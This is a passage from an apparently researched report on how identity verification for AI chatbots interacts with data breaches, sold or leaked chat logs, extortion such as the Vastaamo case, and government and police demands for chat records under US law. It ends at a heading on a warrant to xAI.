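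US law does little to limit how long companies keep images of IDs. Keefner notes that Illinois requires dispensaries to scan every customer's ID but sets no limit on how long anyone may keep the image. Texas and Washington limit the storage of biometric identifiers such as face geometry, but those rules don't cover a photograph of a licence. An Arizona law forbids keeping the evidence of an age check, but it applies to adult websites. On 23 November six members of Congress from both parties wrote to IDScan and four other companies, including Persona, to ask how they secure, share and retain data. Persona checks IDs for both Anthropic and OpenAI.

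Keefner's remedy is to store nothing, so that there is no archive to steal. This would have protected Krebs's 2025 scan, if IDScan's dates are right. It would have done less for anyone who rented a car in the summer of 2026, because an intruder who stays for five months can copy new scans as they arrive. Deletion has the same limitation for OpenAI's age checks. Persona deletes the ID within seven days of a check, which would limit a thief who got in for one night to about a week of documents, but one who went unnoticed from April to September could collect five months of them.

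### Discord's appeals

Discord lost ID photos in a breach despite having a deletion rule. Biometric Update's *Over-retention of age verification data has predictable result in Discord breach* recounts that Discord told users its checkers would delete the scan of an ID upon verification. But users whom age-estimation software had wrongly judged to be children could appeal by sending in an ID, and those images ended up in customer-support tickets, outside the deletion process.

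On 20 September 2025 an intruder used the login details of an outside supplier's employee to get into Discord's support ticketing system, according to teiss' *5CA Denies Involvement in Discord Data Breach*. The intruder wanted a ransom from Discord. Discord first said that a small number of IDs had been exposed, but its *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) put the number of users affected at about 70,000. The tickets could also contain names, email addresses, IP addresses, the last four digits of payment cards and users' messages to support agents.

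The attackers claimed to have stolen much more data. TechRadar's *Discord reveals more on data breach* reports that they told the news site BleepingComputer they had taken 2.1 million ID photos and data on 5.5 million users, and had 58 hours of access through the account of an outsourced support agent. Discord told The Record that the numbers were wrong and part of the attempt to extort money.

The gap between Discord's figure of 70,000 users and the attackers' figure of 2.1 million photos is too large to explain by users sending several photos each. Somebody appealing an age decision might send three images: the front and back of a licence and a selfie. Each user would have had to send 30 to reach the attackers' total, so at least one figure is badly wrong. Discord's is probably more accurate. The attackers had an obvious motive to exaggerate and Discord had a motive to count conservatively,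 but Discord could search its own tickets and says it contacted everyone affected.

Discord blamed the breach on 5CA, which supplied its customer-service staff. 5CA replied that nobody had hacked it, that the incident took place outside its systems, and that it had never handled government IDs for Discord. Engadget's *The company Discord blamed for its recent breach says it wasn't hacked* adds that 5CA's preliminary investigation pointed to possible "human error", without saying whose.

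This dispute may be partly about wording. If the attackers used a support worker's login to enter Discord's ticketing system, 5CA could truthfully say that its computers were secure, and Discord could truthfully say that the attackers came in through a supplier. Their accounts of who handled the IDs are harder to reconcile. Discord says its vendor used the photos to review age appeals, while 5CA says it handled no IDs. Neither company has published evidence that would settle the question, though the answer makes little practical difference to users whose IDs were in the queue.

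AI companies face the same problem with appeals, because a facial age estimate or an automatic flag will sometimes be wrong and users need a way to contest it. Anthropic says it can open a verification record on Persona's platform when it reviews an appeal, which is safer than copying the document into a support ticket. But this depends on staff and users following the procedure. If a frustrated user emails a passport photo instead, it will stay in the support system for as long as the company keeps support messages.

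### Persona's exposed code

Persona matters more to chatbot users than IDScan or 5CA because it holds documents for several AI companies. A different kind of concern about Persona surfaced in February 2026, after researchers found some of its source code exposed online and drew conclusions from it about watchlists and reports to governments. Fortune (2026) noted that Persona was not the first of Discord's suppliers to come under scrutiny over users' data.

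Source code is good evidence of what a program can do, such as compare a name with a watchlist. But verification companies sell the same software to chat platforms and to banks, which must screen customers by law, and each client chooses which checks to run. Code alone can't show that OpenAI or Anthropic switched on a particular check, or that Persona sent any chatbot user's details to a government. Proving either would require the client's settings, a contract, or records of reports sent. The researchers' findings are a good reason to ask both AI companies which checks they have bought, but not evidence that anyone stole users' IDs.

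### Why a stolen ID does lasting harm

A stolen licence scan stays useful for years, whereas a leaked password becomes useless once the user changes it. The licence holder can ask for a new card, and in some places a new number, but will still have the same date of birth and face, and usually the same name and address.

The Nexus scans were also unusually detailed. They included infrared and ultraviolet images, which show security features that people can't see but machines check for. Experts warned Krebs that forgers could use a set of these images as a template for documents designed to get past automated readers. A more thorough identity check therefore creates a record that is more useful to forgers if it is stolen. Stolen documents can also help criminals pass other companies' identity checks.

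Larry Baldwin, a researcher at the security firm Cybera who found his own licence on Nexus, pointed out that lenders commonly accept a licence as proof of identity for new credit. He also warned that the service could expose people in hiding, such as those who have fled a violent partner or entered witness protection. Current software can still match their faces after they change their names and move, so a stalker with an old photograph and a large enough set of licence images could find their new names and addresses.

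IDScan says it is not aware of any misuse of the data. But victims of identity theft seldom learn where the thief got their documents, so the company would probably hear of few cases even if there were many. The FBI opened an investigation on the day of Krebs's first report.

A large collection of stolen licences also makes it easier to identify the author of a de-identified chat log, because it links names to birthdays, addresses and photographs. In a city of 100,000 people, only about three or four share any given full date of birth (100,000 ÷ 365 ÷ 80, if ages are spread evenly over 80 years). If a chat revealed its author's date of birth and home town, a thief would have only a handful of licences to compare. No one has reported an attack like this. It would fail for anyone missing from the database, but it would work against people in it who had never shown an ID to an AI company.

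### From shop counters to chatbots

IDScan's customers were mostly shops, bars, dispensaries and car-rental desks, and its breach is weak evidence of how well Persona or Yoti protect their systems. A chatbot company also has less to gain from keeping a picture of a licence than a bar, which may want scans for marketing, because the chatbot company already has its users' email addresses. However, several AI companies and platforms rely on the same few verification companies, as some 4,000 businesses relied on IDScan, so one break-in could expose users of many services.

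Unlike OpenAI with its age checks, Anthropic publishes no limit on how long Persona keeps an ID and selfie. Claude users therefore can't tell whether the images they submitted this year could still be stolen in 2028.

The Discord tickets come closest to the combination of records that would most harm a chatbot user, because a single ticket could contain a photo of someone's ID, their username and their messages. But those messages were complaints to a support desk, and Discord says the intruder saw nothing else that users had written on the platform. A similar theft from an AI company would expose months of private conversation only if the thief also got into the chat database, or into a support system that gave staff access to it.

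A verification record can be revealing even without the chats. Krebs and his helpers had to combine the timestamps with their own memories, calendar notes and car-rental records to work out who had scanned their licences. Edwards's was probably scanned by a cannabis dispensary. A file stolen from Persona might show which company asked for the check, and when. Anthropic has said that it requires ID from some accounts it has flagged, so an employer or a blackmailer who found a person's passport in a batch of Claude verifications could guess that Anthropic had found something suspicious about that person's account. The guess might well be wrong, since Anthropic also runs routine checks, but the file would not contain the conversation that could show whether it was.

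## Leaked and sold conversations, and blackmail with private records

Conversations are more useful to a blackmailer than ID photos. Thousands of AI chats have become public, mostly because users created a link without realising who could find it. In late 2026 a bankrupt chatbot company put its platform up for sale, along with the chats of millions of users. The best evidence of what a criminal can do with intimate records with names attached comes from Finland, where a hacker tried to extort more than 20,000 psychotherapy patients individually.

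### Shared links and an open database

ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot let users turn a conversation into a web page and share the link. In 2025, security researchers discovered that search engines had indexed many of these pages and that public web archives had saved copies. After a backlash, the companies worked to remove the links from search results, but by then other people had downloaded the chats.

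For *Chatbot Confessions* (2026), Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues analysed 100,342 of these chats, which they had collected in August 2025. They kept only what users had typed. Software first replaced details that have a fixed format, such as email addresses and phone numbers, with placeholders. An open-weight model then checked for private details that have no fixed format, such as an illness or an employer, and flagged 8,131 chats (8.1%).

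| Chatbot | Chats analysed | Chats with private data | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 87,035 | 6,135 | 7.0% |
| Gemini | 10,736 | 1,051 | 9.8% |
| Copilot | 2,571 | 945 | 36.8% |

Copilot's rate is about five times ChatGPT's. People may use Copilot more for office work, or the way the researchers found the links may have skewed the sample.

Most of the 9,623 disclosures the model flagged were minor, such as a mention of where the user lived. But it rated 2,231 of them as high or critical risk, including names next to health or financial details, working passwords, and information about children.

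The true share of chats with private data is probably higher than 8%. Three privacy experts checked a sample of 200 chats and found private data in 31 of the 117 that the model had passed as clean. They agreed with the model on 69 of the 83 it had flagged. If both groups are typical, the share for the whole collection would be about 31%:

0.081 × 69/83 + 0.919 × 31/117 ≈ 0.31

That may be too high, because the researchers picked the sample to include many chats with private data. But Mollaeefar and colleagues point out that people had considered all of these chats fit to share, so chats that users keep to themselves may well contain more private data.

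Long chats were more likely than short ones to contain private data. The researchers split any chat that was too long for the model into parts of about 15,000 characters. Of the 2,036 chats they split, 20% contained private data, and the rate often approached or passed 50% in those with more than 12 parts. Length alone could explain this. If each part had an 8% chance of containing something private, a chat with 12 parts would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.92^12). But 60% of the disclosures in long chats came in the last quarter of the chat, which length doesn't explain. Users may become less careful as they go on, or they may give the background to a problem before the specifics.

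The number of names matters most for blackmail. The model found 1,492, including names of people other than the user, so at most 1.5% of the chats named their user. The model tended to miss personal details such as names and jobs, finding 40 in the sample where the experts found 68 on average, but correcting for that raises the limit only to about 2.5%. Someone who comes across a shared chat can therefore usually read the user's secrets without learning who the user is.

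An unprotected database can expose users' private chats, sometimes alongside their account details. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It held more than a million log entries, some containing users' chats. DeepSeek secured the database after Wiz reported the problem, but it is unclear whether anyone else had found it first.

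### The sale of Character.AI

Companies can also sell users' chats legally. Character.AI's users talk with the same invented characters for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. On 12 October 2026, the company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware under Chapter 11, which lets a business sell its assets under court supervision. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company told users that it was seeking to sell or license all or nearly all of its assets.

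The sale of Character.AI's chat data would cover more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to a description by California's attorney general relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). By that description, each chat is linked to the user's profile, and the records include IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI gave to users it had flagged. Some users had confided in characters posing as therapists. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, describes a test by two consumer groups in which one of these characters promised that anything the tester shared "stays just between you and me".

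When a bankrupt company wants to sell personal data in breach of its privacy policy, US law requires the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser who represents consumers. The attorneys general quoted the statement in Character.AI's policy that the company does not sell personal information. Character.AI argued that the policy permitted the transfer, and ConductAtlas reproduces a clause that allows the company to disclose "certain information" in a sale of its assets. The Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, 39 states and Washington, D.C. asked for an ombudsman. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

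The states had also set nine conditions for handling user data. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's draft contract contained none of them. By late November, attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, D.C., opposed selling the chats on the proposed terms (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

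The buyer is Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which belongs to a venture fund run by a New York investment firm (Faisal, 2026, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*). Its founders set it up one day before Character.AI picked it as a bidder (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contract the buyer signed on 16 November. The contract requires a court order that lets chats and account data move without anyone's further consent and frees the buyer from liability for users' earlier conversations. Character.AI's promises in the contract about user consent and age checks lapse when the sale closes, and the buyer doesn't commit to any privacy rules after that.

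Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's auction with a bid of over $32 million. The company rejects reports that it is selling user data to a data buyer in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). It says it is transferring the data so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and that it will not transfer the accounts or data of anyone under 18. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to close the sale around 31 December.

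The company has a point, since many users would be upset to lose a character they had talked to for a year. It could still have asked them first.

The company's announcement doesn't mention verification data. If Persona kept to the one-week limit that Character.AI described in 2025, it has already deleted nearly all the ID images. The result of an age check has to stay with the account, so it will presumably go to the buyer, along with any date of birth.

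Age checks also determine whose chats are left out of a sale. A 15-year-old who claimed to be 19 and passed the checks counts as an adult, so the buyer will receive that child's chats. More accurate checks would have prevented this, which is an argument in their favour.

If Character.AI had kept verified names in its account records, the same court order could have covered those names. The buyer would then have received millions of legal names and the matching conversations without anybody breaking in.

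### The Vastaamo patients

Vastaamo ran psychotherapy centres across Finland, partly as a subcontractor for the public health service. Its database held patients' names, home and email addresses, and national identity numbers, along with therapists' session notes. Länsi-Uudenmaan käräjäoikeus' *Tuomio R23 3965* (2024), the district court's judgment in the hacker's trial, sets out the charges against him. Prosecutors alleged that in November 2018 he searched the internet for servers with weak or missing passwords, found Vastaamo's, and copied the records of about 33,000 people.

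Vastaamo knew about a breach by March 2019 but reported it only in September 2020, after the hacker sent a ransom demand, according to the law firm Fondia. Its patients went about a year and a half without a warning. Finland's data protection regulator later fined the company €608,000, slightly more than half for poor security and the rest for failing to tell the regulator and the patients.

The hacker, Aleksanteri Kivimäki, first demanded 40 bitcoins, worth about €366,000, from Vastaamo. The company refused. On 21 October 2020 he published 100 patients' records, and the next day another 100. On 23 October he started a program that was supposed to release 100 more each day, but because of a mistake in his commands it published the whole database at once. He could no longer use the threat of publication against the company, and the following day he emailed the patients, demanding €200 or €500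 in cryptocurrency and threatening to publish their records if they didn't pay.

Prosecutors charged him with 20,745 attempts at aggravated extortion and 20 completed extortions, in which the patient paid. Over 24,000 people reported receiving a demand, according to The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach*.

The district court found Kivimäki guilty on all counts in April 2024 and sentenced him to six years and three months in prison. He appealed, and prosecutors asked for the maximum of seven years. The Court of Appeal released him from custody in September 2025 because he had been held so long. In February 2026 it raised his sentence to six years and eleven months, one month below the maximum because he had agreed compensation with some of the victims. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 13 July 2026, which made the sentence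 final (Kaleva, *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu*, 2026). Police then issued a wanted notice, and his lawyer believes he is abroad. Kivimäki has always denied the crimes.

Prosecutors have also charged a man living in Estonia with aiding the attempted extortion of Vastaamo, according to MTV Uutiset. Vastaamo's former chief executive received a suspended sentence in 2023 for failing to protect the data, but the Court of Appeal acquitted him in December 2025.

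Tiina Parikka, one of the patients, told the BBC that the email caused a relapse of the mental health problems that therapy had helped her overcome. The BBC's *Hacker jailed for blackmailing therapy patients* links at least one suicide to the case. A lawyer for 1,500 of the victims said that several had taken their own lives after the leak (Silicon UK).

Vastaamo went bankrupt in February 2021. Another company took over its staff and services but not its patient database. A buyer of Character.AI would find it harder to leave out the chat histories, because they are part of what users come back for.

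### Why mass blackmail is cheap

Blackmail used to take work. Somebody had to learn a secret, find the person it belonged to and make a believable threat. Vastaamo's database did most of this for Kivimäki:

1. Each record contained an email address, so a program could send all the demands.
2. The identity number and session notes could prove to a patient that the sender really had the file.
3. The name made publication harmful, because a colleague or neighbour who searched for it could find the notes. The home address ruled out other people with the same name and told the blackmailer where the patient's family lived.
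4. Patients could pay in cryptocurrency, and the demands were standard amounts, so he didn't have to read anyone's notes to set a price.

As a result, each additional victim cost him almost nothing. He also earned little. Twenty payments of €200 to €500 total €4,000 to €10,000, or 19 to 48 cents for each of the 20,765 demands in the charges. If finding out whose notes each record contained had cost him even one euro per record, he would have lost money.

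A name in a stolen chat log matters most for blackmail. Lermen and colleagues' agent cost $1 to $4 for each attempt to identify a person from text, and Wen and Li could confirm a match for only 3.4% of real interviews. If 1% of victims paid, about ten times the rate in the Vastaamo criminal charges, a blackmailer would earn an average of €0.07 to €0.17 per attempt on an unnamed chat (3.4% × 1% × €200 to €500), far less than the attempt costs. Names in the account records would remove that cost.

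The payment rate is the least reliable number in this calculation. Patients had less reason to pay once their records had been online, so a more careful blackmailer might earn far more. Some victims may also have paid without telling the police. The calculation applies only to blackmailing everyone in a database. A criminal who picks out one judge or executive can ask for €50,000, so the few dollars spent on identifying that person hardly matter.

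A verified name may also be the only thing that lets a blackmailer reach someone who signed up with a throwaway email address.

### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

Vastaamo's patients had talked to human therapists in private rooms, so their case applies to chatbot users only by analogy. The conversations are similarly intimate, at least for people who use a chatbot as a therapist, but a chatbot leak could affect many more people. Character.AI has more than 600 times as many US accounts as Vastaamo had patients in its database.

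However, chat logs are more varied than the Vastaamo records, which were all about somebody's mental health. Most people's logs contain a lot of recipes, homework and computer code. In the collection of shared chats, the model marked only 327 disclosures as purely about health. Private chats probably contain more of these, but a blackmailer would still have to search for them.

That search now takes little computing power. Mollaeefar and colleagues sorted their 100,000 chats by sensitivity in about nine days of processing on a single computer with one graphics card. They did it to study privacy and plan to delete the data. A thief could use the same method to find the chats about affairs, debts and crimes, and tailor each demand to the content rather than send standard demands as Kivimäki did.

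A therapist also knew which patient was in the room, whereas someone other than the account holder may have written a chat, or the account holder may not have meant it as fact. Much of what people type on Character.AI is fiction by design. The account holder can offer these explanations, but a blackmailer doesn't need proof that would satisfy a court if the account holder fears that a spouse or an employer will believe the chat.

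A verified name could make it harder for people to deny that leaked records are theirs. In August 2015, hackers published the user records of Ashley Madison, a website for people looking for affairs. The site had not checked email addresses, so a man whose email address was in the data could say that someone else had entered it. That was much harder for people whose names and home addresses were in the credit card records. Chat logs linked to a passport and a selfie would be even harder to deny.

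Malwarebytes' *The price of ChatGPT’s erotic chat* (2025) says that criminals were using the ID photos stolen from Discord for extortion, but names no source or victim. The claim may refer to the ransom the thieves demanded from Discord itself.

Verification makes little difference when the blackmailer already knows the victim. A former partner who knows the victim's phone passcode can open the chatbot app, photograph the screen and threaten to send the pictures to the victim's family, all without using the company's records. The most useful protection is changing the passcode or deleting the chats.

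## Police and government demands for AI chat logs

Police can order an AI company to hand over chat logs. Orders for user data are still rare for products with hundreds of millions of users, but they are increasing quickly. Most seek a user's identity rather than what the user typed, and identity verification makes it much easier for the company to say who the user is.

### How many demands the companies receive

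OpenAI sorts government demands into three kinds. Non-content requests are for account data, such as a name, email address or payment details. Content requests are for what the user and the model wrote. In an emergency request, the government seeks data without the usual legal papers because someone may be about to die or be seriously injured.

The table shows how many of each type of request OpenAI received and, in brackets, the share that led it to disclose data. The table leaves out the first half of 2025. For 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives only the number of requests.

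| Period | Non-content | Content | Emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29 (62%) | 8 (75%) | 0 | 37 |
| July–December 2024 | 57 (75%) | 13 (77%) | 1 (100%) | 71 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 (65%) | 75 (83%) | 10 (10%) | 309 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |

Between late 2024 and late 2025, total demands rose about 4.4-fold. ChatGPT grew almost as fast, from about 200 million weekly users in August 2024 to 800 million in October 2025, so user growth could explain most of that rise. Demands then rose another 2.6-fold in six months, which user growth can't explain because ChatGPT's audience grew far more slowly.

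More likely, investigators had learned that OpenAI keeps chats and answers valid demands. Pfefferkorn, in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, predicted in October 2025 that other agencies would follow once they found out. Google had already experienced this with geofence warrants, which cover every phone near a certain place at a certain time. It received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026).

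The risk to any one user remains small. In late 2025, OpenAI received about one demand for every 2.6 million weekly users and disclosed data on at most 392 accounts. In early 2026, 78% of the demands did not seek the content of chats.

Anthropic receives far fewer government requests than OpenAI. It reported none for the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received 20 non-content requests and provided data for seven of them (35%), about half of OpenAI's rate. It also received two content requests, covering eight accounts, and provided data for both. Anthropic may be stricter about non-content requests, or it may more often have had no matching account. Neither company publishes its reasons for not providing data.

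Microsoft's figures are harder to compare because they are not specific to AI chats. In late 2025, the company received 190 demands for enterprise customers' accounts and had to provide some data in 94 cases.

### What the counts leave out

The published totals don't include secret national-security demands, which US law lets companies report only in ranges. OpenAI reported a range of 0 to 249 for late 2025, so it could have received none or nearly as many as the 309 ordinary demands. Anthropic publishes its range a year late and reported 0 to 99 for 2024.

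The totals also leave out chats that police read on a suspect's own phone, because police don't need to request those from an AI company. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a vandalism case in which, according to the police, the suspect gave officers his passcode. They found that he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windscreens.

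The largest flow of user information from OpenAI to the police comes from reports the company initiates itself. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports of suspected child abuse to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearing house, about 160 times the number of government demands it received. OpenAI says these reports may contain information about the user and the illegal material itself, and that NCMEC passes them to law enforcement. The number of people involved is smaller, because OpenAI may file several reports about the same user.

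OpenAI's figures don't include demands from private litigants, who use a separate process (OpenAI, 2026). An AI company's figures also wouldn't include demands that police sent to Persona or to a user's email provider. Anthropic counts requests to preserve data (seven in late 2025, covering 29 accounts), but OpenAI's reports omit them. OpenAI also doesn't break its totals down by country or type of crime, so outsiders can't tell whether the 794 demands came mostly from American detectives investigating murders or from more worrying sources.

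### Subpoenas, court orders and warrants

The main US law on these demands is the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to protect electronic messages held by outside companies. The legal standard the government must meet depends on the kind of data it wants.

| Legal tool | Who approves it | What the government must show | What it obtains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A prosecutor, grand jury or agency | The data is relevant to an investigation | Name, address, login times, IP addresses, payment details |
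| Court order | A judge | Specific facts giving reasonable grounds to think the data is relevant and material | Other account records, but not the conversation |
| Warrant | A judge | Probable cause to expect evidence of a crime | Prompts, files and replies |

The wording of the Act would allow the government to get some stored messages with less than a warrant. In 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that this was unconstitutional for email, and technology companies have since generally insisted on warrants for content. OpenAI (2026) also requires a warrant for content but accepts a subpoena for account data. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has a vaguer policy. Pfefferkorn points out in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that xAI asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

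Investigators can ask a company to preserve a user's data while they prepare a legal demand for it. OpenAI will do so for 90 days and can extend that once by another 90, so a chat the user deletes during that time may still exist.

The government generally doesn't have to tell a user that it has obtained these records from a company, so the user depends on the company for a warning. OpenAI promises to notify users before it discloses anything, but a judge can forbid this with a gag order if a warning might, for example, lead the suspect to flee or destroy evidence. In that case, OpenAI tells the user once the order expires.

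A user who is warned of a demand for their chat logs can object before the company complies. In June 2026 Richard Kim, a former chief executive charged with defrauding investors, learned that prosecutors wanted his ChatGPT records from OpenAI. *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege* (Lee, 2026) reports that his lawyers objected that the records would reveal his defence strategy, and that the judge told OpenAI not to respond until she had decided. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) explains that she then let the warrant stand but allowed Kim to claim privilege over particular items later. If a gag order had kept the demand secret from him, he couldn't have objected before OpenAI complied.

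### Whether the Act covers chatbots at all

Pfefferkorn argues that the Act applies to conversations with a chatbot, even though Congress wrote it for companies that carry or store messages between people. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the data that passes between a person's browser and a website as electronic communications, even though only a computer is at the other end. Some courts have also treated search queries as the content of those communications, and prompts are longer than search queries and at least as expressive.

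Federal investigators seem to agree, since one of their warrant applications to OpenAI cited the Act. Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may just have copied the wording from an old email warrant.

On 3 December 2026, however, Judge Corley, a federal judge in California, found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT, as reported in The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited the Act to keep secret the ChatGPT conversations of the person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February. Corley ordered most of the chats released on 8 December.

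The ruling came in a dispute over sealing court documents in a civil case, and the court found only that OpenAI hadn't proved the Act applied, not that it never applies. But if other courts go further, users would lose two protections. The first is the set of hurdles in the table, although the Constitution might still require a warrant for the chats themselves. The second is the Act's general ban on companies voluntarily giving customers' messages and account records to the government. Without that ban, users would have to rely mostly on the company's privacy policy, and those policies usually allow some disclosure.

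### Whether the Constitution protects a chat log

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts government searches, usually by requiring a warrant. For decades, the third-party doctrine limited this protection. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in records he had handed to his bank. Applied literally, that reasoning would remove protection from nearly everything people store online.

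*Chatrie*, decided on 29 June 2026, considerably narrowed the third-party doctrine. Police investigating a credit-union robbery in Virginia had used a geofence warrant to get phone locations from Google. The justices held, by six votes to three, that this was a search, even though it covered only a short period and the data came from a company. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, compared Google's location history to a personal journal and to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when they are stored on Google's servers.

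A chat log fits that description well. But Suarez and Mieczkowski warn lawyers not to rely on *Chatrie* alone, because it concerns location data. They would combine it with *Warshak*, which protects the content of messages.

Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, read the decision as depending on whether the data is highly sensitive and whether the user shared it because they wanted the company to see or use it. Prosecutors can reasonably reply that people send a prompt so that OpenAI's software will read it and respond, whereas they don't turn on location history so that Google can study their movements. The answer is probably that wanting a machine to process a question is different from wanting employees or detectives to read it, but no binding ruling establishes that.

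In December 2025, six months before *Chatrie*, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* that the average user has no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary Google searches. The court left open whether extra privacy measures would change the result, according to Analytics Insight's *Google Search Queries Deemed Public Data in Landmark Pennsylvania Ruling*. *Chatrie* weakens that decision's reasoning but does not overrule it.

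ID documents would probably get less protection under the same test. A user who photographs her passport for an identity check wants the company to look at it, so her verified name seems much more like the bank records in the 1976 case than like a journal. If courts follow this reasoning, the Constitution will do little to protect the record of her identity, even though it will protect what she typed.

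Even a successful challenge to a warrant may not help a defendant, because courts usually admit evidence that police gathered under it in good faith. Justice Samuel Alito complained in dissent that the ruling would not change the outcome for Chatrie, and NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says he is probably right.

### Asking a chatbot for legal advice

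People in legal trouble have started asking chatbots for advice, and some have assumed the answers are as confidential as a conversation with a lawyer. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence after he learned he was the target of an investigation. FBI agents later searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges.

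In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read Heppner's exchanges with Claude. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer, and Claude is not a lawyer. Rakoff also found that the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it collected their prompts and might disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. The work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit, did not apply because Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to use Claude. Rakoff suggested that the result might have been different if they had.

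A New York state judge took a different view in June 2026 and blocked a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records in a private lawsuit, ruling that they were protected legal research and work product (The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026)). An important difference is that this was a civil dispute in state court, while the other case was a federal prosecution.

After *Heppner*, somebody whose verified account leads the police to a chat about their legal troubles can't count on privilege to keep it out of court. The case shows little about the risk of linking identity to chat logs, because the agents found the documents in Heppner's house and knew whose they were without using Anthropic's records.

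### The Maine warrant

In 2025 an undercover agent from Homeland Security Investigations, a federal agency, was talking online with the administrator of several child-abuse websites on the dark web. The agent knew him only by a username. The administrator mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and the replies, which had nothing to do with the crime. In one prompt, he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*.

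In September 2025, investigators obtained a warrant in Maine that identified the suspect by the prompts he had typed on about 18 April and the text of ChatGPT's replies. The warrant ordered OpenAI to find the account and disclose the user's names, login details, IP addresses and other identifying information for April. According to Pfefferkorn, it also sought his other conversations. *Forbes* described the warrant as the first known federal search warrant to seek user data from OpenAI, according to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*.

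OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet in response to the request, and investigators arrested a suspect. Its contents are not public, so it is hard to judge how much the spreadsheet contributed. Abdalla (2026), in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, says the request helped solve the case.

This was a reverse prompt warrant, which investigators use to find out who typed a known prompt. Pfefferkorn considers this one properly limited because the agent sought a single user and had good reason to connect that user with the crime, and because it was very unlikely that anyone else had received the same long replies.

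A reverse prompt warrant based on a common question would mostly identify people who had nothing to do with the crime. Suppose police want to know who asked ChatGPT about a building that later burned down. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had asked about the building, the warrant would return about 800 accounts. At most a few would belong to arsonists, and the rest might belong to tenants, architects and people planning a visit.

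Google has already faced a similar demand over search records. In 2023 the US Justice Department demanded the identities of hundreds of people who had searched for the Democratic and Republican party headquarters in Washington before someone planted pipe bombs there in January 2021. Google had cooperated with earlier warrants in the investigation but fought this one in secret as "grossly overbroad", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026). Google argued that innocent people would come under scrutiny for politically oriented searches.

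The law on such warrants is unsettled. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that a geofence warrant was a "general warrant", the kind of open-ended search the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. In 2023 Colorado's Supreme Court required judges to examine warrants for search histories with particular care, because what people look up is closely connected to freedom of expression. The justices in *Chatrie* sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether that warrant was valid, so they set no limits for prompts either.

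OpenAI's policy offers some protection because it requires a demand to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". The Maine warrant arguably met that standard by quoting distinctive text, but a warrant for everyone who had asked about a particular building would not meet it. However, OpenAI could change its policy, and a court could order the company to comply anyway.

A company can protect users more reliably by making such a search impossible. Geofence warrants had grown to more than a quarter of the warrants Google received in the United States before it moved location histories from its own servers to users' devices in July 2025. Google says it can no longer answer such warrants for that data. AI companies could do something similar by keeping fewer chats or storing them in a form they can't search, though this would make abuse harder to detect.

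Linking verified identities to chat logs could make a broad reverse warrant reveal more people's legal names. Google handled geofence warrants in three steps and gave police names only in the last, after they had narrowed down an anonymous list. In *Chatrie*, they narrowed it to three people. An AI company could follow the same procedure for warrants that search prompts. But if it skipped the anonymous steps, a warrant for 800 users with verified accounts would give police 800 legal names, instead of the mixture of real names, nicknames and throwaway email addresses that unverified accounts would produce.

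### The warrant to xAI

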